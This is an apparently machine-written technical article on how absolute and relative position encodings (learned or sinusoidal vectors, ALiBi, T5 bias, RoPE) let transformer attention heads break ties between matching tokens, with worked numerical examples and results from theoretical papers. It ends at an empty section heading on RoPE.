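# How absolute position encodings let attention heads fix on the first or most recent token

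## How attention heads use position

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their central component is the attention head, which lets one position in the sequence read a weighted average of information from other positions. A head sets these weights largely by comparing the content of the current token with that of earlier ones, and it gives most weight to those that match. Often several match equally well. A contract may mention the same party on every page, and a program may set the same variable on three lines, so content alone does not determine which occurrence the head reads.

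A head can use position to choose among several matching tokens. Some models use an absolute position encoding, which adds a vector for each index in the sequence to the token at that index. Others use a relative position encoding, which makes the comparison between two tokens depend on the distance between them. The type of encoding affects how easily a head can attend to the first match, the latest match, or the first token of the text regardless of what it is.

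### What a head computes

A model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ a head computes three more, using matrices that the model learns in training: a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. The query and the keys determine where the head reads, and the values are the information it picks up there. How strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ depends on the attention score, a scaled dot product of query and key:

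$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

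$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without it, a model being trained to predict the next token could simply read that token. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

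Suppose one head connects a word like *broken* to the noun it describes, and the input is the five tokens *cup after cup was broken*, at positions 0 to 4. The query comes from position 4. If each *cup* scores 3 and the other three tokens score 0, the exponentials are about 20.1 for each *cup* and 1 for each other token, 43.2 in total. Each *cup* therefore receives 46.5% of the attention and each other token 2.3%. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all five would change nothing, and a token that scores 3 more than another always receives about twenty times its weight.

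Each attention layer in a transformer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector at every position before the next layer starts, so the $x_i$ that a later head receives already contains information from elsewhere in the text.

### Attention without position

The two *cup* tokens in the example had to receive equal attention, because in a first layer without position information they have the same embedding, and therefore the same key and value. Reordering the first four tokens as *was cup after cup* would not change the head's output at *broken*.

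A short argument extends this to whole networks, provided they have no mask. Write the input as a matrix $X$ with one row per token, and let $P$ be any reordering of the rows. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey, states the rule for attention with no position mechanism:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

Reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. Let $P$ swap the two cups. Their rows are identical, so $PX = X$, and the rule gives $P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{Attn}(X)$. The outputs at the two cups are therefore identical too. The next layer again starts with two identical rows, so they stay identical however many layers there are.

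The causal mask makes the two *cup* tokens distinguishable. The *cup* at position 0 can attend only to itself, while the *cup* at position 2 averages over *cup*, *after* and *cup*, so the second layer receives a different vector for each. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the mask alone is enough to reconstruct the whole input order. To build a model that ignores the order of multiple-choice options, Egressy and Stühmer had to remove both the ordinary mask and the position encoding.

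A causal mask could supply a position index. Suppose every text opens with the same special token, which occurs nowhere else, and some head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can reach. At position $i$, the opening token then makes up $1/(i+1)$ of the head's average, which is one half at position 1 and one quarter at position 3. A later layer could convert that share into a position. However, the difference between neighboring positions shrinks quickly, and by positions 99 and 100 the shares are 1/100 and 1/101. A proof that the information is present also does not establish that a trained model uses it.

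### Absolute and relative encodings

An absolute position encoding assigns a vector $p_i$ to each index $i$, and the model adds it to the token's embedding $e_i$ at the input, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed vectors in which entries $2m$ and $2m+1$ of $p_i$ are $\sin(i/10000^{2m/d})$ and $\cos(i/10000^{2m/d})$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding. Each pair traces a circle as $i$ increases, with the fastest completing a turn about every six tokens and the slowest taking close to 63,000. They hoped heads would learn to attend by distance, since the vector for position $i+k$ is a fixed linear function of the vector for position $i$. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results, but kept the sinusoids because these might work on texts longer than any in training. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT (which has no causal mask and so reads in both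 directions) instead learned a table with one row per index, up to a maximum length. With either kind of vector, the first-layer key splits into two parts, $k_j = e_j W_K + p_j W_K$, and the second part is the same whatever token is at $j$.

A relative position encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance $i-j$, not on the two indices themselves. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes absolute positions as counted from the start of the sequence and relative positions as counted backward from the current token. Adding a hundred words to the front of a text changes every index in it but not the distances between its tokens, so for the same token vectors the scores stay the same. Three relative schemes are common. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its index, ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance,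 and the T5 bias adds a learned value for each range of distances. In RoPE, the rotation of a single key does depend on its absolute index. Li points out that this dependence cancels only when the head takes the dot product of query and key. None of the three schemes adds a term to the score that singles out a particular index, such as 0.

### What current models use

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that absolute encodings became standard in early transformers such as BERT and GPT-2, and that state-of-the-art models have since widely adopted RoPE. Model reports from 2026 also show wide use of RoPE, though many designs now apply it in only some layers.

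Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 is typical of the mixed designs. Most of its attention layers are local, so each position can attend only to a window of recent tokens, while every fifth or sixth layer is global and attends to the whole context. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the local layers use ordinary RoPE and the global layers use a partial form of it. Gemma 4 still uses absolute position vectors, but for images, where they mark each patch's location. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, also describes partial RoPE. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) goes further by applying RoPE only in the local layers, which have 2,048-token windows. The global layers have no position encoding and rely on whatever positional information the local layers have already written into the vectors.

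Other models do not use RoPE. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, learns a relative encoding, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* contrasts with the more usual RoPE. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding, and Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it the first such frontier-level model he knows of. It gets order information from recurrent layers, placed between the attention layers, that process tokens one after another. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covers dozens of open models. Among those released from late April to November 2026, the entries that specify position encoding list some form of RoPE, a learned relative bias, no encoding, or a mixture, and none lists absolute vectors for the text decoder.

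A global attention layer with no position encoding of its own can still receive information about token order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) finds that when a model combines such layers with local or recurrent ones, the local or recurrent layers implicitly supply relative position to the global layers above them. The only earlier study it identifies, by Puvvada and colleagues, found that these global layers do not represent absolute position.

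This discussion covers only models whose makers publish the design. OpenAI never disclosed the position encoding in GPT-4, and Li could find no disclosure for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as of August 2026. For published designs, it is fairly clear that the effects of a table of position vectors on attention heads occur in GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, and that applying findings about those models to Llama or Gemma requires separate evidence.

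### One name, three values

Consider a context that gives one name three different values and then stops just where a fourth is due:

*lamp red , lamp blue , lamp green , lamp*

Here *lamp* is paired with three colors. Many models start every sequence with a special BOS token. With that token at position 0, the colors are at positions 2, 5 and 8, and the last *lamp* is at position 10. The model has to predict the next token.

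Any of the colors could be correct. If the line records successive settings of a lamp, the current color is *green*, but if the first entry is binding and later ones are errors, it is *red*. In the simplest case, one head copies the answer from the context, and the reply is *red* if that head attends to position 2, *blue* if it attends to position 5, and *green* if it attends to position 8. If the head attends equally to all three, it passes on the average of their value vectors, which favors no color.

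A retrieval circuit is a set of heads that together find an item in the context and copy information from it. One well-known circuit combines a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, with an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and reads what followed it. In the example, the previous-token head is in an early layer. At position 2, it reads *lamp* from position 1 and adds a trace to the vector at position 2 showing that *lamp* came before. It does the same at positions 5 and 8. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the *lamp* at position 10, and the query matches exactly those traces.

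The query matches all three colors, so if the score depends only on the match, each color gets about a third of the attention. A tie-breaking term, a small addition to the score that depends on position, can change that. If it raises one color's score to 3 above each of the other two, that color gets 91% of the attention the three share, since $e^3/(e^3+2) \approx 0.91$. Golovneva and colleagues use a simpler example, finding the last *x* in the string *yyxyyxyy*. A head can tell the *x*s from the *y*s by content, but it needs position to choose between the two *x*s.

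### Four targets

"Attends to the beginning" can describe two different behaviors of a head, and so can "attends to recent tokens". The lamp example is arranged so that the head would attend to a different token in each of these four cases.

| Target of the head at position 10 | Where it reads | What selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0, whatever stands there | the BOS token | index alone |
| The first match | *red*, position 2 | content, then the lowest index |
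| The latest match | *green*, position 8 | content, then the highest index |
| The token just before the current one | the comma, position 9 | distance alone |

Small changes to the text can make selecting a match indistinguishable from attending to a fixed position. Without the commas, *green* is both the latest match and the token just before the last *lamp*. In *cup after cup was broken*, with no BOS token in front, the first match is at position 0, so heavy attention there could come from a head that selects the first noun or from one that always attends to index 0. Adding unrelated text at the front distinguishes the two, because it moves the first match to a higher index. Similarly, adding filler between the last match and the query distinguishes a head that selects the latest match from one that attends to the token just before the query.

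Experimenters can also design tasks in which comparing the content of tokens doesn't help the model. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize (2026)*, the model receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the one a fixed number of places before the last. When this offset is one, the target is the token just before the last.

Attention to position 0 is easy to misread in a plot of attention weights. In many trained models, one token, usually the first, receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. Such a token is called an attention sink. In the lamp example, a head that puts its weight on the BOS token has retrieved none of the colors, so that weight is not evidence of a preference for the first match.

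## Theory: how an absolute position signal selects the first or latest match

In a model with absolute position encoding, the position vectors are the obvious source of a tie-breaking term like the one in the lamp example. Expanding the attention score into products of vectors shows where the position vectors enter and what each product can do.

### The four parts of a score

Let $W = W_Q W_K^\top / \sqrt{d_k}$ combine the head's query matrix, key matrix and scaling. In the first layer, where $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the score is

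$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top$$

*DeBERTa* (2020) describes a variant of BERT that computes such parts separately. It names them content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position, with the query's side first in each name.

The content-to-content part measures how well the two tokens match, regardless of their positions. The content-to-position part depends on the current token and the earlier token's index, so it could make *lamp* attend to low indices regardless of which tokens are there. The position-to-content part depends on the current index and the earlier token, so it could make a head attend to commas only when the current token is at position 500 or later. The position-to-position part depends only on the two indices and has one value for each pair.

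Two copies of a word have the same embedding $e_j$, so the content-to-content and position-to-content parts give them identical scores. In the first layer, only the two parts that contain $p_j$ can favor one copy over the other. Later layers receive vectors that also contain the output of earlier heads, so their scores have more than four parts. But each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, so $p_j$ usually remains available. The lamp example depends on this, because its matches arise in a later layer than the previous-token head.

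Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted the four parts for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT. The two mixed parts looked uniform across positions, and they concluded that a word and its absolute index have little to do with each other. They then trained a version without the mixed parts, with separate matrices for words and positions. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 82.96 for ordinary BERT. This version also treated the classification token at the start of each input differently, so the gain may not come from dropping the mixed parts. Still, the plots suggest that BERT's first layer uses position mainly through the position-to-position part, though a model with a causal mask might differ.

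### A key that scores high with every query

The key at index $j$ always contains $p_j W_K$, whatever the token. Suppose that all of a head's queries also have some component $u$ in common. It could come from a direction that all embeddings share, or all position vectors, or from the constant bias that GPT-2 and BERT add to every query. The score then includes a term that depends on $j$ alone:

$$b(j) = \frac{u \cdot (p_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

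If $b(0)$ is much larger than every other value of $b$, the head attends to position 0 from every position. A matching token elsewhere can attract attention only if its match outweighs that difference.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built such a head by hand. The task, called FIRST, is to accept a string of 0s and 1s if it starts with a 1. One entry of their position vector is 1 at the first symbol of the string and 0 everywhere else. A classification token stands in front of the string, and its query multiplies that entry by a constant $c$. The first symbol therefore scores $c$ and every other token scores 0, which gives the first symbol a weight of

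$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. A lead of 3, which gave each *cup* about twenty times the attention of a non-matching word, is worth little in a long text: among 1,024 tokens it secures only 1.9% of the attention. To reach 99%, $e^c$ has to be $99 \times 1{,}023$, so the lead has to be about 11.5.

### A slope added to the match

A head can select the latest match if $b(j)$ rises steadily with $j$ and the content match comes on top. Let a matching token receive a bonus $B$ and let the position term change by $a$ at each step:

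$$s_j = B\,m_j + a\,j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the token at $j$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. For a fixed query, a penalty that grows linearly with distance has the same effect as a score that rises linearly with position.

In an example with eight tokens, numbered from 1, the matches are at positions 2, 5 and 7, the match bonus is 32, and the slope is 2 per position in either direction.

| Position | Score, rising slope | Attention | Score, falling slope | Attention |
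|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (match) | 36 | under 0.01% | 28 | 99.7% |
| 5 (match) | 42 | 1.8% | 22 | 0.2% |
| 7 (match) | 46 | 98.2% | 18 | under 0.01% |
| Best non-match | 16 | almost none | −2 | almost none |

Without the slope, each match would get a third of the attention. With the rising slope the head reads the latest match, and reversing the slope's sign makes it read the first. The margin is wider for the first match only because the next match is three positions away, which gives a score difference of 6. The last two matches, at positions 5 and 7, differ by 4.

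### When the slope outweighs the match

The slope must be small relative to the match bonus. Over the eight positions it changes the score by 14, well below the bonus of 32. Suppose the bonus were only 10. With a falling slope and the only match at position 7, the match would score $10 - 14 = -4$, while the non-matching token at position 1 would score $-2$. Position 1 would get 77% of the attention and the match about 10%. With a rising slope and the only match at position 2, the current token at position 8 would get 77% of the attention.

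If the slope is too steep, a head meant to read the first match therefore reads the start of the text instead, and a head meant to read the latest match reads the most recent token. A longer text can have the same effect. A head with a bonus of 32 and a slope of −2 finds the first match reliably in an eight-token text, but in a longer text a first match beyond position 17 scores below the token at position 1. The bonus must exceed the total change in the position term over the longest text the head will process to rule this out.

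### A table with an entry for every pair of positions

No function of $j$ alone can direct each position to the token just before it under an ordinary causal mask. The target is position 2 for a query at position 3 and position 499 for a query at position 500, so the score has to depend on both $i$ and $j$. The position-to-position part of the score depends on both because it is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $p_i W p_j^\top$.

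In principle the table can hold any pattern. If each position vector is one-hot, with a single 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, $W$ is itself the table, and a designer can choose a target for every index separately. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, lists one-hot vectors as the simplest way to look up an index. The vectors must be at least as long as the longest text. Each pair of positions also needs its own entry, so setting the entry for positions 500 and 499 does not set the one for positions 501 and 500. With a causal mask, 1,024 positions require 524,800 entries.

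Real heads have less freedom, because the rank of each head's table can't exceed the number of entries in its queries and keys, which was 64 in the 2017 transformer. Ke and colleagues contrast such low-rank tables with tables that depend only on distance, which have $2n - 1$ free numbers for $n$ positions.

A regular pattern can fit into a table of very low rank. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction that needs only $j$ and $j^2$ in the position vector. To find the previous token, the query is $(i-1,\ 1)$ and the key is $(2j,\ -j^2)$, so the score is

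$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \bigl(j-(i-1)\bigr)^2$$

The score peaks at $j = i-1$ and is 1 lower for the tokens on either side and 4 lower for those two steps away. Multiplying the scores by 3 gives the previous token about 91% of the attention. The drawback is that the entries become large, with $j^2$ reaching one million at position 1,000.

The *Cookbook* also describes how to find the previous token with two heads that each select the latest match. One head treats every even position as a match, and the other every odd position. The latest position whose parity differs from that of $i$ is $i-1$, so a later layer keeps the result from the head that matches that parity. This method replaces most of the table with a slope, but the network also needs a signal for whether each index is odd or even.

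### Tie-breaking terms in published proofs

Proofs about transformers often replace softmax with hard attention, an idealization that puts all attention on the highest-scoring position or positions. When positions tie, average-hard attention divides the attention equally among them. Other versions pick the leftmost or rightmost tied position, which corresponds to reading the first or the latest match.

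*The Transformer Cookbook* shows how average-hard attention can select only the first or only the latest match. Let $g$ be the gap between the best score and the next lower score. The construction appends $g$ to the query and a number $t(j)$ to the key, which adds $g\,t(j)$ to the score. For the latest match, $t(j)$ is $-1/j$ or $j/n$, and for the first match it is $1/j$ or $-j/n$, with positions numbered from 1. Each varies by less than 1 over the text, so the added term varies by less than $g$. According to the *Cookbook*, a larger term could give a non-matching position the highest score.

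Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Transducers*, use a similar term to simulate a small programming language with average-hard attention. Where a match is a yes-or-no condition, a match scores 1, a non-match scores 0, and the tie-breaking term is $j/(2n)$, which stays below one half. To select the latest match, they add this term, so every match scores at least 1 and every non-match scores less than one half. They also place an empty default position, with a score of 3/4, in front of the text, so the head attends to it exactly when nothing matches. In a trained model, a BOS token could serve the same purpose, and the same head would then attend to the latest match when there is one and to position 0 otherwise.

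How large the tie-breaking term can safely be depends on the kind of match. When a match requires two numbers to be equal, Strobl and colleagues' construction leaves a gap of only $1/n^2$ between an equal pair and the nearest unequal one, so they shrink the term to $j/(2n^3)$. For 1,024 tokens, the scores of neighboring matches then differ by about 0.0000000005. Hard attention selects the higher score however small the difference, but softmax would give the two matches almost equal weights.

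To get the same choice from softmax, the scores have to be multiplied by a large factor. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, prove how large a factor is enough. Their lemma covers original scores $s_j$ in which the best score exceeds all lower ones by at least 1, and it gives three modified scores:

| Match selected | Modified score | Tie-breaking term | Scale factor |
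|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | $\gamma n^2\,(s_j - 1/j)$ | $-1/j$ | $\gamma n^2$ |
| Latest | $2\gamma n\,(s_j + j/2n)$ | $+j/2n$ | $2\gamma n$ |
| First | $2\gamma n\,(s_j - j/2n)$ | $-j/2n$ | $2\gamma n$ |

The designer chooses $\gamma$, which must be at least 1. In all three cases, the head's output differs from the output under hard attention by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value.

Multiplying out $2\gamma n\,(s_j + j/2n)$ gives $2\gamma n\,s_j + \gamma j$, which is a match bonus of $2\gamma n$ plus a slope of $\gamma$ per position. The worked example has $n = 8$ and $\gamma = 2$, so its bonus is 32 and its slope is 2. The proof shows that every other position scores below the chosen match by at least $\gamma$ for each step of distance between them. Their weights therefore shrink geometrically, and the sum of those weights stays small however long the text is, so $n$ doesn't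 appear in the error bound.

The bound is loose. For $\gamma = 2$ it allows an error of 0.54 times the largest value, but the attention weights in the worked example limit the error to about 0.04. Yang, Strobl and colleagues mostly use $\gamma = 3$, which keeps the error below 0.2. If the values are all 0 or 1, the next feed-forward layer can then round the result to the exact answer.

The term $-1/j$ needs the larger factor because its steps shrink so much as $j$ grows. It changes by one half between positions 1 and 2, but by only about one millionth between positions 1,023 and 1,024. But a model with a causal mask can compute $1/j$ from an even average over earlier tokens if it can detect the opening token. The term $j/2n$ requires the length $n$, which isn't available while the model is still generating text, although a fixed maximum could replace it.

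In the *Cookbook*'s induction head, the tie-breaking term determines the prediction. In the string *ACABDA*, the final *A* has two earlier copies, the first followed by *C* and the second by *B*. The term favors the rightmost match, so the head predicts *B*. Reversing the term's sign would make it predict *C*.

### What length costs

These constructions allow scores as large as the proof requires, but a trained head computes its scores from vectors of limited size. If its position term can span only 16 units over 1,024 positions, the terms for neighboring positions differ by 1/64. Two adjacent matches would then split the attention 50.4% to 49.6%, so the head would nearly average them.

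The same slope separates distant matches well. When two matches are 141 tokens apart, the later one gets about 90% of the attention they share. At 294 tokens it gets 99%, and at 500 tokens, where the scores differ by 7.8, it gets 99.96%. In a test with widely spaced copies, such a head would seem to select the latest match cleanly, but it would fail on the lamp example, where the colors are only three positions apart. *Green* would get 34.9% of the attention the three colors share, and *red* 31.8%.

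Attending to position 0 needs a much smaller range of scores than selecting the first or latest match. The table compares the score lead that gives position 0 alone 99% of the attention with the range that the lemma of Yang, Strobl and colleagues requires when the scores of neighboring positions differ by 2. With that difference, two adjacent matches get 88% and 12% of the attention they share.

| Tokens in the text | Lead for position 0 | Total change in the slope | Match bonus |
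|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 14 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 11.5 | 2,046 | 4,096 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 199,998 | 400,000 |

The lead for position 0 grows with the logarithm of the length, because it only has to outweigh the number of other tokens, but the slope has to grow in proportion to the length, because each additional position requires another full step.

With the scaling that Vaswani and colleagues chose, scores have a standard deviation of 1 when query and key entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so a lead of 11.5 is already large. In a head with 64-entry queries and keys, a bonus of 4,096 would require entries of about 23 if all were the same size. A trained head is therefore more likely to separate distant matches than to separate every pair of neighbors.

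### Hahn's lemma and the ways round it

Michael Hahn proved a general limit of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Changing one token in a text of length $n$ changes any output of a transformer by at most a constant divided by $n$, or $O(1/n)$. The proof assumes softmax attention, weights that don't depend on $n$, position vectors of bounded size, and operations at each position that are Lipschitz-continuous, which means they can magnify a change by at most a fixed factor.

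The reason lies in the softmax. If the conditions keep all scores between $-A$ and $A$, no token can lead another by more than $2A$. Its weight is therefore at most

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)\,e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

A head whose largest possible lead is 11.5 can put 99% of its attention on position 0 when there are 1,024 tokens, but only about half when there are 100,000 and 9% when there are a million. Adding a fixed number of layers doesn't remove this limit.

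The lemma limits how confident a network can be, but the network can still classify every string correctly. Chiang and Cholak's network for FIRST made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. As the strings grew, its output probability moved toward one half, so its predictions became barely better than random guessing by the usual measure of prediction quality. They also found that transformers trained on FIRST can do poorly on strings longer than those in training. The lemma describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so it doesn't prevent a model with a fixed window of 1,024 tokens from attending sharply to one of them.

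Yang, Strobl and colleagues sort the known ways around the lemma by the condition each one drops. One is to let the position vectors grow with the length of the text, so that the scores can grow too. Another is to lower the temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides every score before the softmax. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to $1/n$ multiplies all differences between scores by $n$. A tie-breaking slope of bounded size needs a factor of that order, because the values at $n$ positions must fit in a limited range, so some neighbors differ by at most that range divided by $n - 1$.

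Multiplying the scores by $\log n$, as Chiang and Cholak do, is enough for a head that attends only to position 0. This turns a lead of $c$ into $c \log n$ and the factor $e^c$ into $n^c$. If $c$ is greater than 1, position 0's weight approaches 100% as the text grows. A head calibrated to give 99% of its attention to position 0 at 1,024 tokens would give it 99.95% at 100,000, compared with about half without the scaling. In their experiments, the scaling helped trained models on longer strings in FIRST and improved machine translation on sentences longer than those in training.

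Rounding can also turn softmax into hard attention. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so if the scores are far enough apart, the weights of all but the highest-scoring positions round to zero.

Layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard spread, is applied to the attention output. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that holds the network's small output $s$ next to its negative $-s$, so that normalization enlarges the pair to a fixed size however close to zero $s$ is. This is exact only under the original definition of layer normalization, since all the implementations they know of add a small constant to the denominator. With that constant, the network's uncertainty still grew with length, but it was lower than without normalization.

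Normalization happens after the head has computed its attention weights, so it doesn't change them. In a text with two adjacent matches, a head may attend 50.4% to one and 49.6% to the other, and later layers could in principle amplify this difference into a definite answer. Nearly equal attention weights therefore don't prove that both matches affect the model's output equally.

### Fixed and learned vectors

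The slowest sine wave in the fixed position vectors of 2017 rises steadily for about 15,700 positions, a quarter of its cycle. It rises by only about 0.0001 per position, or about 0.1 over 1,024 positions. A head would have to multiply it by roughly 157 to get a span of 16 units over those 1,024 positions, and by 20,000 to make neighboring positions differ by 2.

Faster waves change more per position but reverse direction sooner. A sine wave with a cycle of about 4,096 positions rises throughout the first 1,024. It rises by 0.0015 per position at first but is almost flat by the end, so it would separate early matches better than late ones. A head can combine several waves into a more even slope over a limited range.

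The cosine entries can single out position 0, because all of them equal 1 there and nowhere else. A query that weights them equally produces the sum

$$b(j) = \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} \cos(\omega_m\, j)$$

where $\omega_m$ is the speed of wave $m$. With the 512 entries of the 2017 model, the sum is 256 at position 0, about 249 at position 1 and about 174 at position 10. The peak is in the right place but broad, so position 1 gets 97% of the score of position 0. To sharpen it, a head needs larger weights or more emphasis on the fast waves.

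*Momentum Attention* (2026) shows that when a model adds the sinusoids directly to queries and keys, the position-to-position part of the score is the same sum with the distance $i-j$ in place of $j$. In that case, an absolute encoding produces a table that depends only on distance and peaks at the current token. In the 2017 design, the head's matrices come between the two position vectors, so its table can also depend on the indices themselves.

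A learned table has no such smoothness built in. Training can give position 0 a very long vector, or one in an unusual direction, without changing the row for position 1. Chiang and Cholak's construction includes an entry that marks a single index, which they justify by citing the practice of learning a vector for each position. A learned table could also have a steep slope over the first hundred positions and none after that.

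The 2017 comparison of fixed and learned vectors measured only the performance of whole models, so it can't show whether the learned vector for position 0 became distinct from the others during training. Finding out requires looking at the rows of a trained table, such as GPT-2's.

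## Theory: what relative encodings can select

A relative encoding uses only the distances between tokens, so it can't supply the term $b(j)$ that an absolute encoding uses to favor low or high indices. Distance is often enough to choose between two matches, but it doesn't reliably identify a fixed position in the text.

### The three formulas

Let $c_{ij}$ be the ordinary scaled product of query and key. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

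$$s_{ij} = c_{ij} - m\,(i-j)$$

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, set the slope $m$ of each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.

The T5 bias adds a learned number for each range of distances:

$$s_{ij} = c_{ij} + \beta_{\text{bucket}(i-j)}$$

T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), gives each head 32 such numbers. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule that assigns distances to them. Each distance from 0 to 15 has its own number. Longer distances share numbers in groups that widen logarithmically, starting with 16 to 18. Because the rule rounds down, all distances from 113 upward share the last number, although the T5 paper puts this limit at 128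 tokens.

RoPE adds no separate term. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates pair $p$ by $g_p$ radians per position. Leaving out the scaling, the dot product is

$$(R^i q_i)\cdot(R^j k_j) = q_i \cdot R^{\,j-i} k_j = \sum_p A_p \cos\bigl(g_p\,(i-j) + \varphi_p\bigr)$$

Here $A_p$ is the length of the query's pair times the length of the key's pair, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle between the two before rotation. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. $A_p$ and $\varphi_p$ come from the tokens' own vectors, so RoPE mixes content and position in a way that ALiBi and the T5 bias don't. In all three formulas, though, the encoding depends on $i$ and $j$ only through $i-j$.

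### Where absolute and relative terms coincide

ALiBi's penalty can be split into two parts:

$$-m\,(i-j) = m\,j - m\,i$$

For any one query, $i$ is fixed, so $-mi$ lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change the softmax output. This leaves $mj$, the rising slope that an absolute encoding can use to select the latest match. An annotated implementation, *Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi)*, uses the same property of the softmax to rewrite the bias.

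In the earlier example, the matches are at positions 2, 5 and 7. With the query at position 8, a match bonus of 32 and a penalty of 2 per token of distance, they score 20, 26 and 30, compared with 36, 42 and 46 under the rising absolute slope. Every score is lower by the same 16, so the latest match still gets 98.2% of the attention. If the penalty becomes a bonus of 2 per token, the scores are 44, 38 and 34, and the first match gets 99.7%, as it did with the falling absolute slope.

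A straight line is the only shape for which this works. Suppose an absolute term $b(j)$ and a distance term $f(i-j)$ produce the same attention for every query. They can differ only by a constant for each query, so their steps between neighboring tokens must be equal:

$$b(j) - b(j-1) = f(i-j) - f(i-j+1)$$

The left side doesn't contain $i$, so the difference must stay the same when the query moves further along the text and the distances on the right change. All the steps of $f$ are therefore equal, and so are those of $b$. This means no distance term can reproduce a mark on a single index, nor can any function of $j$ reproduce a peak at distance 1.

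### How ALiBi and the T5 bias break ties

ALiBi always favors recent tokens, because its slopes are positive and stay fixed during training. In the lamp example, *red*, *blue* and *green* are 8, 5 and 2 tokens before the last *lamp*. If all three match the query equally well, a head with slope 1/2 gives *green* 79% of the attention they share and *red* 4%. A head with slope 1/256 gives *green* 33.7% and *red* 32.9%, so it nearly averages the colors. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes but dropped them because the resulting models did not handle longer texts well.

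An ALiBi head could still select the first match if earlier layers had written a position signal into the keys that outweighed the penalty. This would be easiest with the slope of 1/256, where the penalty is only 4 over 1,024 tokens.

As with an absolute slope, a match that is too far back scores lower than a non-matching current token. Golovneva and colleagues show that this holds for any distance term that selects the latest match, linear or not. For the later of two adjacent matches to score at least $\delta$ higher wherever the pair occurs, the term must fall by at least $\delta$ with each token of distance. A match that adds $\Delta$ to the score therefore falls below the current token beyond a distance of $\Delta/\delta$. With $\Delta = 10$, that limit is 20 tokens for ALiBi's steepest slope and 2,560 for its shallowest.

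Steep slopes can also make attention weights too small for a computer to represent. With slope 1/2, a token 208 places back has a penalty of 104, and $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. *When Attention Goes Blind*, from August 2026, reports that such rounding removes a large fraction of the attention weights and can substantially impair retrieval from the context. The default slopes were still a strong baseline on retrieval tests.

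The T5 bias can favor either near or distant matches, because training sets each number separately. A high number for distance 8 would make the head read *red*, and a high one for distance 2 would make it read *green*. Beyond 112 tokens, however, the bias can't distinguish between matches. If one is 200 tokens back and the other 500, both receive the same number and split the attention equally. A high number for the last group therefore favors distant matches over near ones, but no distant match over another. According to the T5 paper, later layers can become sensitive to longer distances by combining local information from earlier ones.

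### Why RoPE has no fixed preference

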